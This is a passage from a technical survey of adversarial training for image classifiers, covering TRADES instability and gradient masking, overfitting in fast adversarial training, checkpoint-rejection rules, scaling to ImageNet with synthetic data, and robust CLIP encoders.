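Adversarial weight perturbation helps against overfitting, but all ten runs that used it were unstable, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 74% on the true rate of instability. It may have failed to prevent instability because it smooths the loss with respect to the weights, whereas masking concerns the loss with respect to the pixels.

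### How much of the cause is known

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in the training attack with cross-entropy and kept the rest of the loss. The instability disappeared, so the KL attack is part of the cause, at least in their set-up.

Replacing the KL divergence with cross-entropy in the training attack changes several things at once. Cross-entropy uses the label, and it has a useful gradient at the clean image, where the KL divergence has none. It is also the loss that PGD-10 maximises in the evaluation, so training and testing now use nearly the same attack. Keeping the KL divergence but starting the attack from a random point anywhere in the budget would test the effect of the starting point separately. Training with a cross-entropy attack also does not guarantee that PGD accuracy is a reliable measure of robustness,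 as MART's drop under AutoAttack showed.

Beta, batch size and learning rate are also deliberate changes, so with enough seeds a difference in frequency is a real effect of the setting. The effect may arise because a smaller batch and a higher learning rate make training noisier, and a lower beta weakens the penalty for whatever the attack finds, but these explanations are guesses. The comparison between datasets is even weaker evidence, because CIFAR-100 has both more classes and fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, and either could be responsible. Training on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into ten groups would help separate the two.

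The FOSC, the cosine similarity and the gradient spikes all correlate with masking, which makes them useful for detecting it, but any of them could be a symptom rather than a cause.

The networks were also small. Training appears stable for the larger WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at a beta of 6, where Pang and colleagues' five seeds differed by only about a tenth of a point under AutoAttack. However, instability is less likely in that setting because beta is high and there are few classes. Nobody seems to have counted unstable runs for large networks at a low beta.

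No independent replication or rebuttal appears to have been published by October 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026), a combined literature review and testing tool, repeats the finding that hyperparameters can trigger gradient masking in TRADES but does not rerun the experiments. It describes the wider problem of gradient masking as "still evolving".

An older table, from Dong and colleagues in 2021, is closer to independent evidence. It covers ResNet-18 networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The last row adds temporal ensembling, which pulls the model's output on the perturbed image towards a running average of its earlier outputs on the clean one.

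| Method on SVHN | PGD-10 | PGD-1000 | Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 54.51% | 52.22% | 48.66% | 46.61% |
| TRADES | 59.50% | 52.78% | 52.76% | 40.36% |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 59.81% | 58.24% | 54.00% | 51.45% |

TRADES leads PGD adversarial training by 5 points under PGD-10 but trails it by 6 under AutoAttack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps produces only a third of the drop in TRADES's accuracy between PGD-10 and AutoAttack. This looks like the same failure, and it occurred with ten classes and an initial learning rate of only 0.01, so it does not require many classes or a high learning rate. The same paper's TRADES model on CIFAR-100 fell by an unremarkable 5.3 points, from 29.93% to 24.61%.

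Temporal ensembling recovers 11 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and barely changes accuracy under PGD-10. It is also a consistency term, but its target changes more slowly than the one in TRADES. Dong and colleagues present it as a remedy for overfitting late in training. Less overfitting can't explain the 11 points, because the plain TRADES model lost only 1.5 points under AutoAttack between its best and final checkpoints. Steadier targets might prevent gradient masking, which would be worth testing over many seeds.

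### Stable weight gradients and unstable input gradients

Dong and colleagues also concluded that the gradients of TRADES are more stable than those of PGD adversarial training, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and tested whether a WRN-28-10 could still fit the perturbed images. TRADES, with a beta of 6, reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. PGD adversarial training made no progress at perturbation budgets of 2/255 or more, whatever the optimiser, learning rate or network size.

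They argue that TRADES converges because it learns the clean images first. For about the first 25 epochs, its clean accuracy rose but its robust accuracy did not. PGD adversarial training has no clean loss to start from, and its gradient changes abruptly as the weights move. It also converged when they started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial one.

A theorem supports part of this. Let $J$ be the loss of PGD adversarial training on one image and $L$ the clean cross-entropy. Suppose that moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the weight gradient of $L$ by at most $Kd$. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

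$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2 \le \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|_2 + 2\epsilon K$$

The proof compares the perturbed image with the clean one under $\theta_1$, then the two sets of weights on the clean image, then the clean image with the perturbed one under $\theta_2$. The first and third comparisons each add at most $\epsilon K$. These terms remain even when the two sets of weights are almost equal, because the attack may switch to a different perturbed image. The theorem gives an upper bound on how abruptly the gradient can change. It covers only PGD adversarial training, so the claim that TRADES is more stable comes from measurements.

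The two papers measure different gradients, so their findings are compatible. Dong and colleagues measure the gradient with respect to the weights, which determines whether training converges. Li and colleagues' FOSC and cosine similarity use the gradient with respect to the pixels, which determines whether the attack finds adversarial examples. A run can converge smoothly to a network whose input gradients mislead the attacker, and a failing attack may even make convergence easier. Dong and colleagues also used random labels and a beta of 6, while Li and colleagues used true labels and often a lower beta. Dong and colleagues' SVHN model suggests that both findings can hold for the same method.

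### Robust overfitting

An ordinary PGD attack can detect robust overfitting, the decline in robustness late in training that early stopping avoids. Rice, Wong and Kolter identified it in 2020. Dong and colleagues report that, in that work, extra regularisation and data augmentation did no better than early stopping.

In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the robust accuracy of PGD adversarial training fell between its best checkpoint and the end of 200 epochs, from 52.64% to 44.92% under PGD-10 and from 47.74% to 41.84% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks shrank from 4.9 to 3.1 points, whereas it widens in a run with gradient masking.

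TRADES overfits less in this way. On CIFAR-100 it lost 2.2 points under PGD-10 and 1.2 under AutoAttack between the best and final checkpoints.

The usual measure is the robust generalisation gap, which *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines for an attack $A$ as

$$\mathrm{Gap}_A = \mathrm{RobAcc}^A_{train} - \mathrm{RobAcc}^A_{test}$$

Dong and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained using TRADES with augmentation and weight decay, still had a 48-point gap between training images (97.28%) and test images (49.16%).

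One explanation for robust overfitting is that the training labels are too confident for some images. Perturbed copies of an image near the decision boundary should get low-confidence predictions, but the label puts all the probability on one class, so a network that fits such labels exactly has memorised noise. Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where the labels are still appropriate, and two networks trained from different seeds largely agreed on which images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85. With temporal ensembling, PGD adversarial training ended at 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below its best checkpoint.

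*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the surrogate losses used in training, which it argues produce weak attacks. It reports that training with a different attack, BETA, eliminates the problem. With early stopping, however, BETA training performs only about as well as ordinary adversarial training, so its main benefit is that the stopping point matters less.

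### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of PGD accuracy during single-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds. Plain FGSM training had 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255 it had 0.00%, although its clean accuracy was 84.89%. Adding strong noise before the step gave 41.65%, and the paper's method of changing the attack norm gave 42.43%.

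Teymourian and colleagues traced the failure to the fixed step length. They attacked a network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of other lengths and found that accuracy was high at some lengths and very low at others. The network had become robust only at the distances of its adversarial training examples, a pattern they call epsilon overfitting. Varying the step length during training made the failure less likely.

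They also propose an early warning that uses only gradients the training already computes. PertAlign is the cosine similarity between the input gradient at the start of the attack and the one at its end:

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x+\eta, y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta+\delta, y)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the random start and $\delta$ the step. In their FGSM run it began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Fifty batches are enough for a script to react. The KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs, which they also tracked, responded later, so the consistency term itself makes a poor alarm.

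A consistency term does not prevent this failure either. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared two single-step methods on a ResNet-18 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). FGSM-RS starts from random noise, while FGSM-MEP starts from accumulated earlier perturbations and adds a squared penalty on the difference between the outputs before and after the step.

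| Final model on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP | 88.07% | 80.03% | 11.40% | 3.74% | 0.08% |

One interpretation is that the perturbation starts to carry information about the class, and the network learns to predict the label from it, much as a backdoored network responds to a planted trigger. On training images, accuracy was at least as high on attacked copies as on clean ones. Fine-tuning on clean images fixed the problem only briefly. Penalising weights that are far from their layer's average had a more lasting effect.

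In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which images trigger catastrophic overfitting. They split each batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Larger perturbations did not cause catastrophic overfitting when applied to images the model classified confidently, but they did when applied to the least confident group, mostly images that the model already misclassified. TRADES also has difficulty with misclassified images, because it trains the model towards a wrong target for them, but no experiment has linked this problem to catastrophic overfitting.

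The multi-step attack in TRADES guards against catastrophic overfitting, and Li and colleagues' unstable runs are a different phenomenon. Catastrophic overfitting is obvious under PGD-10, but a TRADES run with gradient masking looks better than a sound run under the same attack. Detecting the masking requires an attack that doesn't depend on the gradients PGD-10 uses.

### What to log and when to reject a checkpoint

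Set aside 1,000 validation images and use the same ones every epoch. Apart from Square Attack, the following measurements are cheap.

| Log each epoch | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Clean loss and consistency term, separately | clean loss stuck near $\ln C$, for $C$ classes |
| Clean and adversarial accuracy on training batches | a gap that closes within an epoch or two |
| Validation accuracy under FGSM and PGD-10, with random starts | FGSM rising while PGD-10 falls |
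| Validation accuracy under Square Attack | a value below PGD-10 |
| FOSC and gradient cosine similarity, averaged over a few batches | a sudden change from the run's own recent values |
| Gradient norms of the clean loss and the consistency term | a spike in the second |

The alarm in the first row concerns training that fails outright. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports this failure in detectors that separate photographs from generated images. Under PGD adversarial training, the loss hovered around 0.69, or about $\ln 2$, which is the loss from giving both classes equal probability, so the detectors were guessing. With TRADES, the loss sometimes fell slightly, but neither clean nor robust accuracy on validation images improved. The loss and clean accuracy are enough to reject these models without running an attack.

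Square Attack takes the most compute. At 5,000 queries per image, 1,000 images need up to five million forward passes, which is more compute than two epochs of TRADES on CIFAR-10. Using 200 images and 1,000 queries per image reduces this to about a tenth of an epoch. However, the standard error is then around 3 percentage points and the attack is weaker, so this version can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

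Some reasonable rules for rejection follow from the cases above:

1. **Reject a checkpoint if PGD-10 accuracy is 8 points or more above Square Attack accuracy** on all 1,000 images, with the full number of queries. If the difference is smaller but clearly positive, run AutoAttack before going on.
2. **Reject it if accuracy under FGSM matches clean accuracy, or if PGD-10 accuracy has dropped to near zero.** Go back to a checkpoint from before the fall and change the training attack, because further training rarely helps.
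3. **Prefer an earlier checkpoint if validation accuracy has been falling under both PGD-10 and Square Attack** while adversarial training accuracy rises. This is robust overfitting, and the earlier model is usually fine.
4. **Do not accept a masked epoch because the run healed later.** Judge each saved checkpoint on its own results.
5. **Rank the remaining checkpoints by the share of images that survive both attacks,** and run AutoAttack on the best few. For TRADES, a loss of more than about 10 points from PGD-10 is reason to reject. The sound CIFAR runs described here lost 4 to 5.

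If every checkpoint from a run fails, the next step is to train again with a new seed. If that run fails too, the remaining options are to raise beta, enlarge the batch or lower the learning rate, one at a time.

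## Scaling to ImageNet and to more training data

A loss that trains reliably on CIFAR-10 may not do so on a larger problem. Scaling up can mean using a larger network, moving to a photograph dataset with more classes, or training on more images. Record-setting papers often change all three at once, so experiments that change only one are more informative.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, for 50 epochs with nearly the same recipe. Accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 was 46.5% with 28.6 million parameters, 52.3% with 50.1 million and 54.3% with 88.6 million. Both increases in size were by a factor of about 1.75, but the first raised accuracy by 5.8 points and the second by 2.0.

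More classes make the task much harder. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) adversarially trained XCiT-S12, a small vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another). On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 54.8% accuracy under APGD on the cross-entropy loss. On all 1,000 classes, with the same basic recipe and about ten times as many images, it reached 71.7% clean accuracy and 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, which explains part of the fall in robustness but not the fall in clean accuracy.

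Increasing image size alone does not necessarily reduce robustness. When Singh and colleagues tested their best two-step model on images 256 pixels wide instead of 224, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, although the attacker could alter 31% more pixels.

### Training on images without labels

The consistency term needs no labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Most methods still assign some label to these extra images, because a model could satisfy the term by giving every image the same output.

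Robust self-training has two stages. First, an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled images and assigns labels (pseudo-labels) to the unlabelled ones. Adversarial training then uses both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues credit the idea to three groups working in 2019. One was Carmon and colleagues, whose *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* combined pseudo-labels with the TRADES loss.

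A wrong pseudo-label probably harms TRADES less than PGD adversarial training. PGD adversarial training uses the pseudo-label as the target for the perturbed copy, whereas TRADES uses it only in the clean loss. The consistency term in TRADES still trains the model to give a stable output around the image, which is useful whatever the class.

Unlabelled data can also repair the harm that adversarial training does to clean accuracy. In Raghunathan and colleagues' linear example, where the first two true weights are 1 and 0, one extra training point raised the expected squared error from 1 to 2.75 because the second coordinate varies ten times as much as the first. Unlabelled inputs reveal these variances. Self-training still fits the extra point, so the first two weights must add up to 1, but it otherwise keeps predictions on unlabelled inputs close to those of the ordinary model, whose first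 two weights were zero. It therefore minimises

$$\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$$

The solution is $\theta_1 = 10/11$ and $\theta_2 = 1/11$, and the expected error falls to $(1 + 10)/121 \approx 0.09$. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression, self-training reaches the best possible robust error without raising the clean error above that of ordinary training.

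The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with its result. Self-training with images from Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone for every labelled set size they tried. It helped most when there were few labelled images.

### Generated images and scaling laws on CIFAR-10

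Later work replaced collected photographs with generated ones. A generator that takes a class as its input supplies a label with each image, so no pseudo-labelling is needed. Debenedetti and colleagues compared generated images with pretraining, using TRADES and a ten-step attack for every CIFAR-10 run at a budget of 8/255:

| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
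| CIFAR-10 only | 82.84% | 39.49% |
| CIFAR-10 and synthetic images | 80.01% | 47.88% |
| Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 90.06% | 56.14% |

The synthetic images raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8. Pretraining on real photographs from a different task raised robust accuracy by 16.7 points and clean accuracy by 7.2. Transformers need a lot of data, so a convolutional network might gain less from either.

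The volume of generated data has grown quickly. Pang and colleagues' squared-error sweep used one million generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, that newer diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, produce better training data. The classifiers trained on these images, which also used the TRADES loss, led RobustBench. One CIFAR-10 record used 50 million additional images, a thousand for every image in the original training set.

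These records don't isolate the effect of data, because record-setting models usually combine more data with better training settings and wider networks. Gowal and colleagues showed how much ordinary training settings matter on CIFAR-10 in their 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to separate these influences. They fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, which predict robustness from model size, dataset size and the quality of the synthetic images. Their best model reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the previous best was barely above 70%. The laws also showed that earlier record-holders had used their computation inefficiently, partly because of image quality.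 Better images make adversarial training more efficient, and poor ones limit how much scaling can improve robustness.

The laws predict a plateau near 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to attacked images that no longer show their original class and fool people too. Yang and colleagues had found that images of different CIFAR-10 classes lie much further apart than the usual perturbation budget. Both findings can be true, because a perturbation of 8/255 may be too small to turn a blurry cat into any particular photograph of a dog, yet large enough to leave people unsure which animal it is. If the predicted plateau is right, a model at 74% can improve by about 16 points in practice, rather than the 26 needed to reach 100%.

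Zimmerli and colleagues also measured scaling for 36 vision models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4. But their attacks were image corruptions, geometric masks and style changes, with no limit on the size of the change. Scaling data and model size in this way does not replace adversarial training against small worst-case perturbations. Debenedetti and colleagues note that ordinarily trained residual networks and transformers both have 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

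Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, investigate whether large synthetic training sets inflate leaderboard scores by closely resembling the benchmark's test images. A model trained on such data could be robust on the test set but less robust on new photographs, even if its gradients were perfectly informative. A newly collected test set would reveal this gap, but no attack on the existing one could, including a stronger version of AutoAttack.

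### Why ImageNet models use another loss

The success of TRADES on CIFAR-10 has not carried over to ImageNet, and the reasons are poorly documented. Early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet did not use a consistency loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained on single-step attacks and obtained robustness to such attacks. It also described label leaking, in which a model scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones because the attack uses the true label to build its perturbation and the model learns to read the label from it. The TRADES attack uses the network's own prediction instead of the true label, which should reduce this risk, but the prediction usually matches the label and could leak in the same way.

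In 2018, Kannan and colleagues scaled multi-step PGD adversarial training to ImageNet as the baseline for adversarial logit pairing, a consistency loss that later failed against stronger attacks. They used 50 machines with 32 images each, for a batch size of 1,600.

The most direct evidence about TRADES is in two footnotes. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tried TRADES on ImageNet at 4/255 but left it out of their comparison because they could not get "consistent and competitive results". They give no accuracies, no beta and no description of what went wrong. The wording suggests that some runs finished with low accuracy and that results varied between runs, but this could fit masked gradients, failed training or merely low robustness.

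Inexperience with the method is an unlikely explanation, because the same researchers trained good TRADES models on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for a WRN-40-8 with a smooth activation function at 8/255. The stronger attack tries every wrong class in turn:

| Method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Attack on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
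| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Local linearity | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

TRADES does worse than PGD adversarial training under the untargeted attack but slightly better under the stronger attack. The ranking on ImageNet could therefore also depend on the attack, and Qin and colleagues used only untargeted and randomly targeted attacks there. Targeting all 1,000 labels could have taken several days on 50 GPUs.

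Their own method casts doubt on one explanation for the failure of TRADES. The local linearity regulariser also adds a penalty to a label loss on the clean image. It looks for the perturbation at which the loss $\ell$ departs furthest from a straight-line prediction,

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|$$

and penalises both this departure and the change that the straight line predicts, $|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)|$. If the clean loss is 0.5, the straight line predicts 0.9 and the true loss at the perturbed image is 1.2, the two penalties before weighting are 0.3 and 0.4. Together they bound the rise in loss, which is 0.7. On ImageNet, this method reached 47.0% under the untargeted attack with two attack steps during training, compared with 39.7% for PGD adversarial training with 30. Each figure rests on 1,000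 images, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. A clean loss plus a penalty for local change can therefore work at 1,000 classes. What failed must be more specific to TRADES or to its settings, such as the KL divergence, the attack's starting point or the value of beta.

The one direct comparison is on a smaller problem, Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues trained some models with TRADES and others with PGD adversarial training, and the TRADES models remained usable at every beta they tried. Full-sized photographs alone therefore do not make TRADES fail. But the perturbation budget was only 0.005, about a third of the usual 4/255, and the dataset has far fewer than 1,000 classes.

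No controlled comparison of TRADES and PGD adversarial training on the full ImageNet dataset appears to exist. Such a comparison would need to use the same network, initial weights, number of attack steps and tuning effort for both methods, then evaluate the trained models with AutoAttack.

### How the leading ImageNet models train

The models that raised the ImageNet record used cross-entropy or a close relative of it on perturbed images:

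| Model | Training loss on perturbed images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | cross-entropy | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | cross-entropy | 75.18% | 56.28% |
| AdvXL, largest model | match between image and caption | 83.9% | 71.0% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a framework that raised the size of the largest adversarially trained network from about 200 million parameters to one billion, and the training set from about one million images to more than one billion. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each perturbed image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. A frozen text encoder converts the captions to vectors.

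The stated reason for choosing PGD adversarial training is its reputation for robust performance and computational efficiency. Wang, Li and colleagues do not claim to have tried TRADES and found it worse. Efficiency is a better argument on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet training uses very few attack steps and the fixed overhead of TRADES then weighs more. Counting forward and backward passes together, with the clean output stored during the attack, one update takes:

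| Attack steps | PGD adversarial training | TRADES | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 14% |

A short attack may also suit TRADES less well, because the direction of the attack's first step depends on the random starting noise. This hardly matters with ten steps, but with one or two it could make the training examples weaker. Nobody has tested this explanation on ImageNet.

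AdvXL saves most of its computation through a two-stage schedule. The network first trains for a long time on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. With a medium-sized transformer, using images 112 pixels wide in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, the same model reached only 39.3%. The number of attack steps mattered only in the second stage, where one step gave 50.6%, two gave 52.3% and three gave 52.5%.

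The most recent record comes from more data rather than a new loss. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack after scaling both the synthetic data and the model. ImageNet evaluations usually use 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.64 points near this accuracy, so the 0.54-point lead over AdvXL is too small to establish which is more robust. AdvXL is also still in use, for example in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which includes its image encoders among the robust models it compares.

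### Telling the failures at scale apart

Papers describe quite different problems as poor results or collapse. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy.

| Run on ImageNet | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, Qin and colleagues | results neither consistent nor competitive | unknown |
| ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation, Debenedetti and colleagues | 0.08% clean accuracy | failed training, at the level of guessing |
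| PoolFormer-M12 with a weight decay of 0.5, Debenedetti and colleagues | training collapsed | failed training |
| XCiT-L12 with a one-step attack, Debenedetti and colleagues | 52.22% under PGD-10, 43.78% in the final robustness test | partly masked gradients |
| XCiT-S12 with the usual transformer recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues | 71.68% clean, 28.70% under AutoAttack | low robustness |
| All methods at 16/255, Qin and colleagues | 6.1% to 7.5% under an untargeted attack | low robustness |
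| Synthetic-data training, Wu and colleagues | oscillating loss | unstable training, then overfitting |

Only the first row concerns TRADES. PGD adversarial training has also failed on ImageNet, so a single failure of TRADES is weak evidence against its loss function.

XCiT-L12 had higher accuracy than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 (52.22% against 51.50%) but lower accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy (46.14% against 47.58%), so relying on PGD-10 alone could easily have been misleading. Debenedetti and colleagues retrained the larger model with a two-step attack, and its AutoAttack accuracy rose to 47.60%, above the smaller model's 45.24%.

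The ordinary XCiT-S12 recipe had a less visible problem. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how closely a short attack approached the loss that a 200-step attack reached:

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

If a one-step attack raises the loss to 2.0 and the long attack raises it to 2.5, $d_1$ is −0.2. Under the usual recipe for ordinary training, short attacks raised the loss much less than the long one throughout training. Lighter augmentation and more weight decay made this gap much smaller and the final model more robust. The low accuracy was therefore partly due to training on weak examples.

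Heavy augmentation improved Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T from 41.6% to 46.5% under AutoAttack, which seems to contradict the advice to use light augmentation. The difference comes from the initial weights. Singh and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images, and their attempt to combine heavy augmentation with random initial weights failed. Pretraining also helped by itself, raising robust accuracy from 34.4% to 44.3% for a small transformer with a convolutional stem, which processes the image through several small convolutions.

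### Whether 1,000 classes should make TRADES less stable

In experiments with up to 200 classes, Li and colleagues found that runs with masked gradients became more frequent as the number of classes rose. We can only infer whether this trend continues to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

At 1,000 classes, a high beta can lead the model to produce a constant output instead of learning. This pushes users towards a low beta, where masking is most frequent, so the range of safe beta values could shrink from both ends. TRADES also keeps both the clean and the perturbed images in memory during the weight update, so it may need a smaller batch on the same hardware, and small batches also made masking more frequent.

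The cause may instead be the number of training images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500, and ImageNet has about 1,280. If so, ImageNet should fall between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ImageNet experiments also use half the perturbation budget and batches about ten times as large, both of which probably help.

The good record of PGD adversarial training at 1,000 classes doesn't settle the question. In Li and colleagues' experiments, masking disappeared when cross-entropy replaced the KL divergence in the training attack, and all the successful ImageNet models above were trained with attacks on a label or caption loss. It is reasonable to expect some masked runs on ImageNet at a low beta, but there is no basis for estimating how many. The word "consistent" in Qin and colleagues' footnote fits this expectation but doesn't confirm it.

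### A plan for scaling up

The following plan assumes ImageNet at 4/255. It treats PGD adversarial training as the baseline that TRADES has to beat.

1. **Start from a network trained on clean images.** This gave the largest single gain in several of Singh and colleagues' experiments, and it avoids the early phase in which a constant output competes with learning. Train the baseline first, with a two-step attack, to make sure that the data pipeline and the learning rate work.

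2. **Run a pilot on 100 random classes with a small network.** Compare PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and the TRADES loss with a cross-entropy attack. Use betas of 1, 3 and 6 and at least three seeds for each. Debenedetti and colleagues chose their recipe from 32 such pilot models, and its direction held on the full dataset, but the size of the gains did not. Warming up the budget added 4.4 points in the pilot and 0.7 on all 1,000 classes, while lighter augmentation added 3.8 and 9.4.

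3. **Run a second, shorter pilot on all 1,000 classes,** with images 112 pixels wide. The first pilot cannot detect a problem that depends on the number of classes. Repeat the most promising setting with several seeds, because a single good run says little about stability.

4. **Warm up the budget.** Raise $\epsilon$ linearly from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs and scale the attack's step size with it. Pang and colleagues saw almost no benefit from this with residual networks on CIFAR-10, so it matters mainly for transformers and for random initial weights. With TRADES it also makes sense to start with a low beta and raise it once the clean loss is well below 6.9, the value for guessing among 1,000 classes.

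5. **Keep the batch large.** Singh and colleagues used between 756 and 1,392 images per update, depending on the network. If TRADES doesn't fit in memory at that size, add up gradients over several smaller batches before each update. Change the learning rate whenever the effective batch changes.

6. **Check the strength of the training attack.** On a few hundred images, compare the divergence that the training attack reaches with the one after 200 steps, as in $d_k$. If the gap is large or growing, add a step before changing anything else. Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks show the danger at a budget of 8/255: training with one or two PGD steps gave 0.0% under their strongest attack, and training with four gave 45.91%.

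7. **Use targeted APGD between full evaluations.** With 40 steps and three restarts, its result was within about 1 to 2 points of AutoAttack in Singh and colleagues' tests. Choose checkpoints on separate validation images. For their larger networks, one-step attacks gave several checkpoints nearly the same score, so they switched to ten steps.

8. **Run the full AutoAttack at every decision that would be expensive to reverse:** at the end of each pilot, soon after the budget reaches its full value, before moving to a larger network, and on the final model. On 5,000 images, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 0.7 points. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet. For the final model, it is worth adding more target classes on a subset of the images.

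9. **Leave larger budgets and full resolution until last.** Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained at 4/255 for 25 epochs at 8/255 and reached 33.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 28.7% for an earlier model trained at 8/255 from the start. Those models differ in architecture as well, but the short second stage costs far less than a new run.

Models intended for a smaller target dataset may not need TRADES training on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet with labels and used TRADES only during 20 epochs of fine-tuning. Their largest model reached 57.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 35.08% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

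## Applying consistency losses to pretrained vision-language and language models

When a pretrained network is fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the new task replaces the old one. But many pretrained models have no single task, and other systems depend on their outputs, so training them to resist attacks must leave their ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged. The usual solution is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and train the fine-tuned model to match, on perturbed inputs, the frozen copy's outputs on the corresponding clean inputs.

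In TRADES, the clean output changes during training, so a model can reduce the consistency term to zero by giving the same output for every input. A frozen target prevents this, but its mistakes are permanent because no label loss can correct it.

### Robust image encoders

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, trained together on 400 million images with captions. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and matching images and texts get similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes a text $t_k$ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

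$$f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the classes need no training examples of their own. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, also get their visual input from CLIP's image encoder, so an attack on the encoder affects them too.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, the label-based baseline. For an image with label $y$, it minimises

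$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\ln\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

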